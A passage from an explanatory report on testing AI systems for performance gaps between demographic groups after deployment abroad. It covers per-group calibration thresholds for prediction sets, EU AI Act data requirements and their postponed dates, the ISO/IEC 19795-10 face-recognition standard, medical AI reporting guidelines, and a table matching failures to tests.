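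A group here is a combination of answer and background, such as waterbirds on land. To keep coverage from depending on the mix of groups, the developer sets a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's calibration cases. Each group's coverage is then at least 90% on average, as long as its cases have the same distribution in calibration and deployment. The system doesn't need to know the right answer to choose a threshold. For a bird on land, it uses the threshold for waterbirds on land to decide whether to include "waterbird" in the prediction set, and the threshold for landbirds on land to decide whether to include "landbird".

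Separate thresholds raised coverage of waterbirds on land from 51% to 85% without changing the network. The 85% is below the 90% target partly because it is the lowest of four noisy estimates. The average over the groups was 90%.

Octadion and colleagues also compared this remedy with five training methods, four of which aim to improve accuracy on the worst group, using two image datasets and four networks. The choice of training method changed the worst group's coverage by up to 36 percentage points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with separate thresholds. On the waterbird example, the best method for worst-group accuracy reached 85% coverage with a shared threshold, no better than the ordinary network with separate ones. A buyer who needs reliable prediction sets can thus get most of the benefit without retraining, though training still matters for accuracy.

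Calibration needs only modest data. With 100 cases from a group, the group's true coverage will typically be within 3 points of the target, and with 1,000 cases, within 1 point. But a vendor with only ten cases from group B can't promise coverage close to the target.

The sets also get larger. For waterbirds on land, the average set grew from 1.08 answers to 1.28, so the system more often gives more than one answer. This may harm the decisions of people who use the sets. Octadion and colleagues cite an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues (2025) in which equalising coverage led to the largest differences between groups in the quality of people's decisions, because some groups got less helpful sets. If staff will act on the sets, a silent trial should also measure set size in each group.

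Separate thresholds require a record of each person's group. When the researchers predicted the group from the picture instead, coverage stayed within 2 points of the original in 30 of 34 cases. They advise against doing this for individual decisions because it assigns a guessed sensitive label to people who haven't provided one.

These tests covered only changes in the mix of groups. If group B patients abroad differ from those at home, the vendor's threshold for group B is also wrong, and the clinic needs local cases to recalibrate it.

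### What laws and standards require

Few buyers currently have a legal right to any of these tests. The strongest requirement, in the EU's AI Act, doesn't apply yet.

The Act's data rules cover systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include remote biometric identification and AI safety components of products, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the people the vendor intends to use the system on. The data must also reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's intended purpose requires. A vendor that trained a model only on Americans would have trouble meeting these requirements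 for a hospital in Portugal.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these rules, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, shows that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

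The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help vendors test their models group by group.

The meaning of "sufficiently representative" is still unsettled. European standards bodies missed two deadlines for supplying detailed technical standards, first April 2025 and then August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The Act applies to systems used in the EU, so an Indian or Kenyan buyer would have to write similar terms into its contract, and should make sure that the vendor's stated purpose names the buyer's country.

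Buyers of face recognition systems can refer to the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). It requires testers to write a plan before they start, listing the groups, the error rates, the size of difference they want to detect and the number of people they need. They must also report how the test conditions differ from real use. Under the standard, testers should not guess people's groups from their photographs, because the same flaw in an image could then affect both the guess and the match score.

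The ISO/IEC standard leaves it to regulators and buyers to limit how large the differences between groups may be. A vendor can therefore follow it in full and report a false match rate (FMR) nine times as high for Kenyans as for Poles. The contract has to contain the limit, for example an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 for every local group at one threshold. The standard is voluntary, and ISO/IEC lists it as "to be revised". The German standards body DIN lists a revision project of the same title that began in January 2025.

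Medical guidance mostly covers what researchers should report. Baydili and colleagues describe CONSORT-AI, for reports of clinical trials of AI, and SPIRIT-AI, for the plans of such trials. FUTURE-AI covers a system's whole life, with principles that include fairness, robustness and "universality". These guidelines make it easier for a hospital to see whom a study tested. They don't oblige a vendor to test its model on the hospital's own patients, so the hospital has to ask for a silent trial itself.

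### Which failures each test catches

| Failure | Reweighted results | Worst-subgroup estimate | Silent local trial | Division of the drop | Coverage by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rises because group shares change | Yes | Gives an upper limit | Yes | Yes | Only for prediction sets |
| The model does badly on a subgroup that nobody named | No | Yes, if recorded attributes reveal it | Only if the subgroup is common locally | No | No |
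| Probabilities are wrong because the disease is more or less common | No, but shows the effect on decision costs | No | Yes | Yes, if the tester compares people by outcome | No |
| The old threshold lets through too many local impostors | Yes, if the vendor reports pairs from the same group | No | Yes | No | No |
| A gallery of local faces produces too many alerts | Rough estimate | No | Yes | No | No |
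| Local cameras, scanners or records differ | No | No | Yes | Only if the two sets of data overlap | No |
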